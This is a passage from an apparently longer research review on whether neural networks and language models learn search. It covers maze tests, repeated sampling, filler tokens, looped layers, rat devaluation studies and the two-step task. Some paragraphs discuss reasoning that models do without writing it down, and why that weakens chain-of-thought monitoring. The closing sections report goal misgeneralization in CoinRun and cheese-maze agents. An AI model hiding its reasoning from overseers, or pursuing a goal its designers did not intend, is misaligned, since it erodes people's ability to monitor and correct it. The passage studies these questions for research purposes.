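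### Learning an algorithm and learning to search

Knutson and colleagues use "learning an algorithm" to mean learning a correct and interpretable procedure that scales to harder problems. Some such procedures, like dead-end filling for mazes without loops and the exclusive-or rule for Nim, don't require comparing alternatives. A network could also search without learning a scalable algorithm, if it compared several short plans and chose the best but never extended this to longer ones.

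Passing both the size test and the computation test is good evidence of a scalable procedure that works in repeated steps. It rules out memorization and any set of rules that finishes in one round. But many procedures of this kind are not search, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the network compares possible futures.

Researchers use terms such as "search" and "learned optimizer" differently. The FAR AI post calls the maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but notes that the network's range of goals is very limited. Dead-end filling is not search under the stricter definition from Taufeeque and colleagues, because it does not compare competing plans.

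Results on chess puzzles also suggest that these networks gain least from extra rounds on tasks where comparing alternatives matters most. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that extra rounds helped only modestly on chess but greatly on mazes and digit strings. Tran and colleagues tested networks on harder chess puzzles. With standard training, accuracy peaked at 81% after 30 rounds and fell below 1% by round 50. Adding the training method from Bansal and colleagues kept accuracy at 83%, only slightly above that peak. Tran and colleagues say that such networks lack explicit mechanisms for verification, structured exploration and backtracking. The comparison with mazes is imperfect, because the puzzles' difficulty ratings come from human players and may not measure how much computation a puzzle needs.

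### A maze that requires a choice

A maze test for search would need at least two routes of different lengths to the finish, and would have to accept only the shortest. The network should also have trained on mazes with loops, so that unfamiliarity with them doesn't explain a failure. It should have to output the first step at the fork, because a map of squares would let it avoid choosing a branch. Dead-end filling would leave both branches open, so a network that relied on it would have to guess and would be right about half the time.

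Local rules could still give the right answer if, for example, the shorter route usually started toward the finish. To prevent this, the shorter route should start away from the finish in half of the mazes. Matched pairs of mazes that differ only far from the fork, like the pairs suggested for Sokoban, would also help.

A network could pass even this test without ever forming a complete route. Suppose each square stores an estimate d of its distance to the finish. The finish has d = 0, and in every round each other open square s updates its estimate to

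d(s) = 1 + the smallest d among its open neighbors.

If the other squares start with very large estimates, the correct distances spread outward from the finish. At the fork, the network only has to step toward the square with the smaller estimate. Taking the smallest value compares partial routes, so this procedure counts as search under a generous reading of the definition. The maze test could distinguish it from dead-end filling, but not from a search that builds several complete routes and picks the shortest.

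Adding a locked door and its key would make the task harder, because the best move from a square would depend on whether the walker had the key. But the network could handle this by storing two distances for each square, one with the key and one without.

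## Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and filler tokens in language models

Researchers can give a language model extra computation in four ways. They can let it write more reasoning before it answers, collect many independent answers and pick one, put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer, or run some of its layers several times for each token. All four can raise accuracy, as thinking steps did for the Sokoban network, but they add different kinds of computation.

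| Extra computation | What it adds | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Longer written reasoning | More steps in sequence, and text that serves as memory | The model makes use of intermediate results |
| More independent attempts | More chances to succeed | The model sometimes produces a correct answer |
| Filler tokens | More calculation side by side, but no more steps in sequence | The model can spread its work over extra positions |
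| More rounds of a repeated block | More steps in sequence, without text | The hidden calculation had not finished |

If a language model uses extra computation to extend a tree search, the search should reach only a few steps deeper. Performance should therefore improve on problems just beyond the model's old depth limit, and that limit should move less when each step offers more choices. Few experiments on language models have varied depth and the number of choices separately, so most of the gains can't be checked against this prediction.

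### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a policy with no foresight picks an acceptable step 85% of the time. It completes a ten-step solution in 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of its attempts. If q is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct (q = 0.2) and the model makes 10 independent attempts (k = 10), the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If a checker can recognize a correct solution, accuracy therefore rises from 20% to 89%, even though no single attempt involves comparing alternatives.

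Repeated attempts also take more computation on deeper problems. To reach the same 89%, this policy needs about 56 attempts on a 20-step problem and about 290 on a 30-step one. Tree search also needs exponentially more computation as problems get deeper, so this pattern alone doesn't distinguish repeated attempts from tree search.

The model and the checker together meet the strict definition of search, because they generate several plans, evaluate them and select one. But the comparison happens outside the network, and it would work just as well if the network used only heuristics.

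In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on worked math solutions and tested it on 500 competition problems. The model solved about 40% of the problems with one attempt at each, and close to 85% when they allowed 64 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

If every problem had a 40% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would solve 99% of them. The problems still unsolved after 64 attempts must have had much lower chances. At 1% per attempt, 64 attempts succeed only 47% of the time. More attempts therefore keep helping on hard problems long after they stop helping on easy ones. This could look like more reasoning on the hard problems.

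Repeated attempts can help even without a checker. Xiang and colleagues also took the most common of the 64 answers. With a model that had completed only 15% of its training, this beat single answers from the fully trained model. A correct answer that appears in 20% of attempts can win such a vote if each wrong answer appears less often.

### What writing adds to a forward pass

A forward pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get around this limit by outputting an intermediate result and using it as input for the next step.

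A model with 80 layers that writes 500 tokens can therefore run a calculation up to 40,000 layers long if the intermediate results fit into the tokens. It can also look up earlier results in the text instead of computing them again.

Many procedures other than search need both of these. Xiang and colleagues give the example of evaluating

(x² − 1)(x + 1) / (x³ − x) − 1/x

at x = π. The answer is 1, because the fraction simplifies to (x + 1)/x. Without written steps, GPT-4o and Claude did not get this right even once, while a model that writes out the steps can factor, cancel and subtract one step at a time. This is a routine simplification with no need to explore alternatives.

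We would therefore expect written reasoning to help more as the number of steps grows in any long calculation, whether or not it involves search. A more informative test would add wrong turns to a problem without lengthening its solution, as suggested for Sokoban, because only a model that searches in writing should then write more.

Xiang and colleagues point to a related result for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On the easiest competition problems, its output was about as long as a human solution, and on harder ones it was far longer. Its reasoning also returned to earlier points and repeated itself, much like the record of a tree search. They take this as a sign that its training included examples of search, but do not claim that it runs a tree search when it answers. The difficulty levels also don't distinguish problems that need long solutions from problems that lead to many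 wrong turns.

### Writing out an A* search

Some models clearly search in writing because they were trained to. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to find shortest paths through mazes. Some models gave the path directly. Others first wrote out a complete run of A\*, with an entry for each position the algorithm discovered or expanded. Each entry gave the position's coordinates, the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining.

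On more than 90% of new mazes, the models that wrote out the search reproduced the algorithm's record, thousands of tokens long, without error. For a record of 2,000 tokens, that requires an accuracy of about 99.995% per token. The direct models wrote about a tenth as much and still did worse, even when they were much larger.

As the mazes grew, the direct models' accuracy dropped rapidly, while the models that wrote out the search stayed comparatively accurate. For this comparison, Lehnert and colleagues generated 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained a shortest path. A model with only a 5% chance of finding a shortest path per answer would pass 96% of the time under this rule. The direct models' drop is therefore more serious than it looks, but the other models' high scores are a weaker measure of how reliable a single answer was.

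This result shows that writing out a search can help, but it doesn't show that the direct models failed because they couldn't search. With large enough training sets, the direct models matched the weakest of the models that wrote out A*. More training data doesn't add layers to a model, so at least part of the original gap came from what the direct models had learned, not from a limit on what a forward pass can compute. Larger mazes also usually have longer paths and more wrong turns, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of choices.

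Writing out the search helped much less on Sokoban. Among models with 175 million parameters, the direct model solved 95.7% of 200 new levels and the one that wrote out A* solved 95.2%. The model that wrote out A* did better only at finding the shortest solution, which it found on 93.2% of levels, compared with 90.0% for the direct model.

Lehnert and colleagues did not publish results for these maze models under different token budgets. Xiang and colleagues tested different budgets on a model that writes out its search in an arithmetic game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (They call the game Countdown in the text but the Game of 24, a similar puzzle, in the graph's caption.) The success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

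Search could produce this curve. Suppose there are two choices per step and the depths of the problems range evenly from 1 to 20. Each doubling of the budget takes the search one step deeper and solves another 5% of the problems. But independent attempts by a policy with accuracy p per step typically succeed up to a length of about

log k / log(1/p),

which has the same form as the depth formula for tree search, with 1/p in place of the number of choices. At p = 0.5, each doubling of the number of attempts also adds one step. We know that this model searches from its training and its text, and could not have inferred it from the curve.

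### Revision, and reasoning that goes on too long

Researchers can rule out luck by comparing one long chain of reasoning with independent attempts that use the same amount of computation. Xiang and colleagues describe such a comparison by Snell and others (2024), who trained a model on sequences of wrong solutions followed by a correct one. When the model could revise its answer repeatedly, its accuracy rose by 6% to 7% before leveling off. Its accuracy was also higher than with the same number of independent attempts, so it must have been using its earlier answers.

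That rules out repeated luck as the full explanation, but not plan refinement, since a plan refiner works by revising one solution. In their own version, Xiang and colleagues let the model decide when to stop. It wrote an average of 2.45 solutions for the easiest problems and 5.84 for the hardest. But even the best run improved accuracy by only 2% over the starting model, so a model can put more effort into hard problems without using it well.

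Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Suppose that each time a model reviews its answer, it corrects a wrong one with probability 0.10 and abandons a right one with probability 0.05. With enough reviews, the formula from Dziri and colleagues for errors and repairs gives an accuracy of about 67%, regardless of the initial accuracy. Reviewing therefore helps on problems where accuracy started at 40% and hurts where it started at 80%. This would fit Claude's behavior on the easy puzzles in the Apple study, where it often found the correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones. A search could avoid this problem by keeping its best solution, provided its evaluation was good enough to recognize that solution.

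Lehnert and colleagues also found that shorter written searches can go with higher accuracy. They had their smallest Sokoban model write 32 solutions for each training puzzle, kept the shortest solution that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on the solutions they kept. After three rounds, its written searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*, and the share of levels it solved optimally rose from 90.8% to 93.7%. The extra training may account for some of the improvement, but the length of the text is still a poor measure of how much useful search it contains.

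The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Sebastian Raschka notes in a 2026 article, published in translation by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, that GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. Raschka explains that stronger models make fewer mistakes and have to backtrack less. A shorter chain of reasoning could therefore mean that a model has better heuristics, or that it does more of the work without writing it down.

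### Filler tokens

Filler tokens add length to a text without adding content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman studied the simplest kind, a row of dots between the question and the answer, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and math benchmarks with the dots than without them. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a small study at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reported a similar result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

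The extra tokens could help in principle. A transformer computes internal states at every position, including the dots, and the computation at each position can use everything before it. As a discussion on Redwood Research's blog explains, the model can therefore process the problem at the dots' positions and use the results at the position that produces the answer. Filler placed before the problem could not help in this way, because the computation at those positions has no access to the problem.

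However, filler tokens do not lengthen the chain of calculation. A state at one layer can only feed into higher layers at later positions, so an 80-layer model still has 80 layers in sequence no matter how many filler tokens the prompt contains. Filler might let a model examine more options in parallel, but not follow one option through more steps than its layers allow. If filler tokens support a hidden search, they should help mainly on problems with many options, rather than on those that need many steps in sequence.

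More recent models do benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, required models to answer math problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Some runs added filler tokens, usually a count from 1 up to some number, and others repeated the problem several times in the prompt.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | No extra tokens | Best result with filler | Best result with repeats |
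|---|---|---|---|
| 907 mostly easy competition problems | 45.2% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Generated arithmetic expressions | 46–47% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

The content of the filler hardly mattered. On the competition problems, dots gave 50% and meaningless Latin text gave 51%. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

The gain was larger on arithmetic, where each problem is an expression with five to seven operations, such as additions and multiplications, on numbers between −99 and 99. These problems have no alternative plans to compare, so the gain can't be evidence of search. Greenblatt says the results are also compatible with filler helping only with arithmetic, even on the competition problems, many of which involve a lot of arithmetic.

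The gain also leveled off quickly. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two, and 59.9% with both five and 40. We would expect this if the extra positions let the model do more in parallel but the number of layers still limited how many steps it could do in sequence. A direct test would compare expressions with the same number of operations but different depths. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) and ((a + b) × c) + d both have three operations, but a model can do both additions in the first at the same time, while the second needs three steps in sequence.

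Filler harmed some models. GPT-4.1 gained little or nothing from short filler, and a count to 1,000 reduced its accuracy on arithmetic from 15.8% to 11.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the prompt counted to 100 before the answer, but rose to 68.3% with ten copies of the problem. The model could evidently use extra positions, so the count itself must have interfered somehow. A drop after adding filler therefore doesn't show that a model has no hidden calculation to extend.

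### Reasoning without writing, measured across models

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. It covers 43 benchmarks and rates questions by how long they take people. GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this time has roughly doubled every year since 2019. Greenblatt found that repeating the problem lengthened the time by a factor of about 1.3 for the models that could benefit from it, which would be equivalent to less than five months of progress at that rate.

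However, the time a person takes to answer a question is an unreliable measure of its depth. A question may take three minutes because the person has to look many moves ahead, do a long multiplication or remember an obscure fact. In the last case, a model that knows the fact needs only one step.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text reasoned better without written steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

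Reasoning that a model never writes down matters for safety because people can't read it. A better text-prediction score doesn't show what form that reasoning takes, since the improvement could come from learning more facts, more heuristics or longer hidden procedures. The star-graph results from Xu and colleagues are more informative because the researchers varied the depth and the number of arms separately.

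### Repeating a block of layers

A language model can also perform more sequential steps without writing more text if it is built to run the same block of layers several times for each token. The maze solvers that ran longer on larger mazes used this design. Geiping and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) describe such models' results on reasoning tasks as promising, but note that the models need as much computation as far deeper networks.

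This way of adding computation without text is the closest to the thinking steps in Sokoban, and it has the same weakness, which is that many procedures other than search, such as dead-end filling, also improve with more rounds. Gains on general math benchmarks don't show whether the number of rounds a model needs depends on depth or on the number of options.

In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used repeated layers in GPT-6 Astra. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of calculation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That difference is small compared with the increase for the maze solver, which ran for 100 times as many rounds on large mazes as in training. If each layer takes the model one step further ahead, doubling the layers would at most double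 how many steps ahead it can look.

### Training a model to look ahead

Noci and colleagues tried to train look-ahead directly. An ordinary language model has to commit to each token before it works on the next. In their method, called latent lookahead, the model feeds its hidden state back into its input several times before choosing a token. They train the first of the resulting hidden states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after it, and so on. The hidden states can all influence one another, and the model then uses the first one to choose its next token.

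Researchers trained small two-layer transformers from scratch and compared them with ordinary ones and with models given the same number of "pause" tokens, which are filler tokens included in training.

| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Which of two points a graph connects to the start | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
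| 7 × 7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The paper's introduction gives the gain on 9 × 9 Sudoku as 15% to 35%. The improvement on mazes is six more solved out of 200, which could easily be chance, but the Sudoku gains are much too large for that. More layers could not replace the method, since an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved only 80% of the small Sudokus.

Extra computation explains part of the gain. When Noci and colleagues kept the repeated passes but did not train the intermediate states to predict future tokens, the model still did better than an ordinary one, but worse than with the full method.

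But looking ahead in Sudoku doesn't have to involve search. Suppose a row in a 4 × 4 puzzle reads "_ 2 _ 4", so that 1 and 3 are missing, and the third column already contains a 1. The third cell must then be 3, which leaves 1 for the first. An ordinary model has to fill in the first cell before it reaches the third. A model with latent lookahead can work out the third cell and then go back to the first, without ever trying a 3 there.

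The hidden states support this reading. Noci and colleagues found that as the model added hidden states, the probabilities in the first one gradually shifted from a mixture of digits toward the correct digit. They describe this as iterative refinement and as exploring several continuations at once. Accuracy fell when they prevented earlier hidden states from drawing on later ones. Both findings fit a model that keeps several candidate digits for each cell and narrows them down, which is closer to plan refinement than to comparing complete solutions.

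A puzzle with 50 empty cells may have a forced move at every point, so the number of empty cells does not show whether a puzzle requires search. A better comparison would use two sets of puzzles with equally many empty cells, one solvable through forced moves alone and the other only by trying a digit and following it to a contradiction. A gain on the second set would be much better evidence of search. It is also unclear whether the method works for general language models. When Noci and colleagues added it to two existing models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on math and logic were mixed, and overall about the same as with ordinary training.

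## Moved goals and changed rewards

In another test, researchers train an agent, then move the goal or change what earns a reward. They keep the rest of the environment, the problem's size and the amount of computation the same. Adding walls during play, or giving a chess network a different objective, changes other parts of the problem. The researchers then check whether the agent adjusts immediately, before it has had time to learn from new successes and failures.

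When a goal moves or a reward changes, a planner should adjust at once, because it works out where its actions lead and compares the outcomes. An agent that has only stored which actions were rewarded in the past should keep acting as before until it learns from new experience. Psychologists tested rats for this difference long before anyone trained a deep network, and experiments on animals and people have revealed many of the test's weaknesses.

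### Rats in mazes and at levers

Around 1930, the psychologist Edward Tolman let some rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding any food. On day 11 he put food at the end. By the next day, according to a UCF Pressbooks textbook, these rats had caught up with rats that had found food there from the beginning. Tolman called this latent learning and argued that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze while they wandered.

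Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, made an existing reward worse instead of adding a new one. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. In a test where the lever delivered nothing, the first group pressed it less than the control group.

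The lever had to deliver nothing during the test, or the rats could have learned then that pressing it now produced something unpleasant. Later tests confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference either. The rats must have stored which food the lever produces, not just that pressing it was good.

A rat can also fail this test for reasons unrelated to planning. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Right after the sugar session, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the first group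 performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often.

In a follow-up experiment, the rats also performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to experience its new disgust for the sugar before the disgust changes actions far from the reward. They attribute the drop in the second action to a simpler conditioned reaction. On their account, the second action passed the test without planning, and the first failed because the rats had not yet learned the sugar's new value.

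Long training can also make behavior insensitive to changed rewards. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) note in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that animals at first adjust to a devalued reward but may stop doing so after extensive practice. Researchers usually interpret this as a shift from planning to habit. If something similar happens in neural networks, which may train for a billion steps, the finished network may plan less than it did earlier in training.

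### A stored table of future visits

An agent can adjust to new rewards without looking ahead if it has stored where its actions usually lead. The successor representation is a table that stores this information. For each state, or situation the agent can be in, the table lists how many times the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan.

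*Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let R be the list of current rewards, T the table of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's present behavior, and γ a discount factor below 1. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted rewards one step later, two steps later and so on:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR.

The table M does not depend on the rewards. When the rewards change, the agent only has to multiply the old table by the new list of rewards. It can build up M gradually by recording which states follow which, and it never has to simulate a sequence of moves.

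Suppose a learner stands at a fork where left leads to A, with a reward of 10, and right leads to B, with a reward of 1. Ignoring the discount, the table's row for "left" contains one visit to A and none to B, so left is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10, and right is worth 1. If we swap the two rewards and let the learner see them, left is worth 1 and right is worth 10. The learner goes right on its next visit, although it has looked no further ahead than before.

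The next test restores the original rewards and swaps the connections, so that the red room leads to B and the blue room to A. The learner starts in the red and blue rooms several times, but never at the fork. It corrects the rows for the two rooms, but the row for "left" still contains a visit to A. When it returns to the fork, it goes left because it predicts a reward of 10, but it gets 1. A planner that has stored single steps would combine "left leads to the red room" with "the red room leads to B" and go right.

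| What the learner uses | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the connections swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values of the two actions | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | right | left (wrong) |
| Planning with single steps | right | right |

Adjusting to a new reward is therefore evidence against simple habit but not evidence for planning. The devaluation result is also consistent with the table, because if the row for pressing the lever lists a certain food and that food's value falls, the value of pressing falls too.

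The same goes for latent learning. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated agents that combined a successor representation with neural networks. The agents explored a 10 × 10 grid or a maze like Tolman's for 50 trials without reward. Once a reward appeared at the goal, they reached it sooner than agents that had started with the reward in place and no prior exploration.

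Their agents also reproduced a less well-known finding about rats. Exploration helps more when each trial ends where the food will later be than when the animal wanders for the same time and leaves from anywhere. Where trials end should matter to a successor representation because it records where the agent's own habits take it. It should matter less to a planner that has learned every step of the maze.

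### Separating the table from planning in people

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a 2017 study that tested people with both the reward swap and the connection swap. Participants first saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Afterward, they said which starting image they preferred.

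The 58 participants changed their preference after both kinds of swap, but more after the rewards changed than after the connections did. Stored values predict no change in either case, and pure planning predicts an equal change in both, so neither alone explains the result. The researchers proposed that people combine a successor representation with some planning. People also took longer to answer after the connections changed, which fits this explanation if they planned more in that condition.

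But a planner would show the same difference if it learned new connections more slowly than new rewards. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment. In one condition, only a reward changed, but the change made a different later choice the best one. Suppose the left room has two doors, and a player always uses the one worth 3 points. Then the other door's prize rises to 20. The player still expects only 3 points from going left, because its table counts visits made under the old habit.

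People adjusted about as poorly in this condition as when the connections changed, even though they only had to learn a new reward, so slow learning of connections can't explain the result. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) uses all three conditions and also simulates this rival explanation, with a planner whose learning rate is 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections.

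A learner could also connect the new reward with the first choice after the change but before the test. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* examines whether people do this by replaying earlier experiences during breaks. The learner could then choose correctly at the fork by looking up a stored value. The final choice alone doesn't show when the learner made the connection.

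### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment makes one change and takes one measurement per animal. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task in which something changes on every trial. A participant first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to state a, and B usually leads to state b, but on 30% of trials a rare transition leads to the other state. In either state, the participant makes a second choice and may get a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants do better if they keep learning.

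The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in b by chance and gets a reward. A learner that repeats what worked will choose A again. A planner will choose B, because B usually leads to b.

In numbers, suppose both states start with a value of 0.5 and the reward raises the value of b to 0.75. The planner computes

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575,
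value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675,

and switches. The simple learner raises the value of A itself from 0.5 to 0.75 and stays.

| Transition and outcome | Simple learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common, reward | stay | stay |
| Common, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare, reward | stay | switch |
| Rare, no reward | switch | stay |

These are tendencies, so researchers estimate them over many trials. If the chance of staying depends on the combination of transition and reward, they take this as a sign of planning. But an agent with a successor representation could produce the same pattern by storing 0.7 and 0.3 in a row for action A and multiplying them by the current values of a and b.

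The original task also gives participants little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best version of the planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the best simple learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning does not improve performance on this task. Some people plan anyway, perhaps because the instructions explain how the task works, but an animal or a network in training may not plan.

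### The planner's pattern without planning

Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version in which planning earns more rewards. The common transition has a probability of 80%, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner now won a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%. But the simple learner also began to show the planner's pattern, even though it ignored transitions.

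The cause was a selection effect. When the agent picks the better action, it gets a common transition and a reward 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a rare transition and a reward 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When it picks the worse action, each happens 16% of the time. If the agent picked both actions equally often, 80% of rewarded common trials would follow the better action, and 80% of rewarded rare trials would follow the worse one. The simple learner usually already favored the better action, so it was more likely to repeat its choice after a rewarded common trial than after a rewarded rare one.

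Correcting for whether the agent had picked the better action eliminated the false pattern. It also reduced the real planner's pattern by about a third, because the same selection effect had inflated it.

No such correction works against the other two strategies that Akam and colleagues describe. The first, called reward-as-cue, consists of four rules:

- After a reward in a, choose A.
- After a reward in b, choose B.
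- After no reward in a, choose B.
- After no reward in b, choose A.

If the agent chose A, landed in b and got a reward, it would choose B under these rules, as a planner would. The rules also give the same choice as the planner on the other three kinds of trial. An agent could learn them by trial and error and then apply them indefinitely without updating any values.

The rules also work fairly well. Between reversals they pick the better action 80% of the time, so they earn a reward on 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% = 60.8% of trials. Each reversal lowers this rate a little, but it stays above the simple learner's 59.4%, so training by reward could well favor the rules. An analysis that looks further back than the last trial can still distinguish them from a planner, because they use only that trial, while a planner's choices depend on several earlier ones.

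The second strategy, called latent-state, is much harder to detect. The agent estimates which of the two states currently gives more reward and chooses the matching action. If it starts undecided, one reward in state a raises its estimate of the probability that a is the better state to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Because the estimate builds up over several trials, the agent's choices depend on earlier trials much as a planner's do. It won about as many rewards as the planner, but it used a fixed rule to turn its estimate into an action, without predicting where the action would lead.

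Akam and colleagues could tell the two strategies apart by fitting a model of each to the choices and checking which fitted better. They used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas a person in the original task completes about 200 trials.

They do not think this undermines most results on people. Human participants learn the structure of the task beforehand and stop long before they could discover these shortcuts by trial and error. The objection is more serious for heavily trained animals, and perhaps for people who have had much extra practice. Doing a second task at the same time no longer disrupts these people's apparently planned choices.

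Choices that look like simple learning can also mislead. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines whether they come from agents that select whole sequences of actions. An agent that planned "A, then the left option" as a unit might repeat the unit after a reward, whichever state it had passed through, so its choices would look like those of a simple learner.

### A recurrent network and a harder version

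The objection applies equally to trained networks. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a two-step task by model-free reinforcement learning and then froze its weights. The network still adapted from trial to trial because its memory retained recent choices and rewards. Its choices showed the pattern expected of a planner.

This shows that a model-free training method can produce behavior that looks model-based, but not that the network plans. Over many reversals in training, a network can learn the regularities they share, and a recurrent memory is well suited to estimating which state currently yields more reward. The network could therefore have learned something like the latent-state strategy.

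One improvement is to change the connections during the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version in which common transitions occasionally become rare and rare ones common. A reward in state a then no longer always means that A is the right choice. If the connections were normal half the time and reversed the other half, the four reward-as-cue rules would pick the better action 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other, for an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also uses such reversals in its simulations and signals each one explicitly.

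Even this version has a shortcut, though a more complicated one. The task has two possible arrangements of rewards and two of connections, which makes four situations. An agent could store the right action for each situation and use recent trials to identify the current one. Akam and colleagues expect this to be considerably harder to learn, but a network trained on enough reversals might manage it, so reversals are most informative when training did not include them.

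### The coin and the cheese

Tests on deep reinforcement learning agents usually move the goal to a place it never occupied during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known ones, which used randomly generated video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went skillfully to the end of the level.

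In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese at various places near the corner also did this, unless those places covered quite a large area.

A test that moves the coin needs a baseline, since an agent running to the right may hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a trained agent that collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's better handling of obstacles could explain the difference. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and in one example it jumped up and down at the end of the level with the coin behind it.

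Langosco and colleagues also replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The agent walked through it in all 114 cases, even though the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to that estimate. An agent that looked ahead and chose the action with the best estimate should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The result is some evidence against a search that uses this estimate, but the agent could still be searching with a different objective, such as getting as far right as possible, or following a learned rule to keep moving right.

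### Searching for the wrong goal

Failing to follow a moved goal is weak evidence against search, because the system may be searching for a different goal. Suppose a programmer runs A* on the maze but mistakenly sets the top right corner as the destination instead of the cheese. A* will find a shortest route to the corner in every maze and ignore the cheese wherever it is. It will fail the moved-goal test just as a heuristic policy would, even though it finds its route entirely by search.

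This is goal misgeneralization, and it is a confound because the test measures both whether the agent can work out a route and whether it has the goal the researcher intended. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization can occur without an internal optimizer, and that their experiments did not demonstrate or address one.

One proposed formal method distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its abilities. It calculates how probable an observed path is if the agent is heading for some square on the grid, averaged over all possible goal squares, and how probable the path is if the agent is following some arbitrary rule that assigns moves to squares. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9% of goal-directed behavior both to a policy that reached the moved goal and to one that went to the goal's old position. It gave less than 7% to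 a policy that had memorized a single path and got stuck when its starting point changed.

A policy can get a high score without searching, because a table listing the best move for every combination of position and goal would produce the same paths as search. On a grid with 100 open squares, the table would have 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. That is not many for a neural network to store, and general rules could replace most of them.

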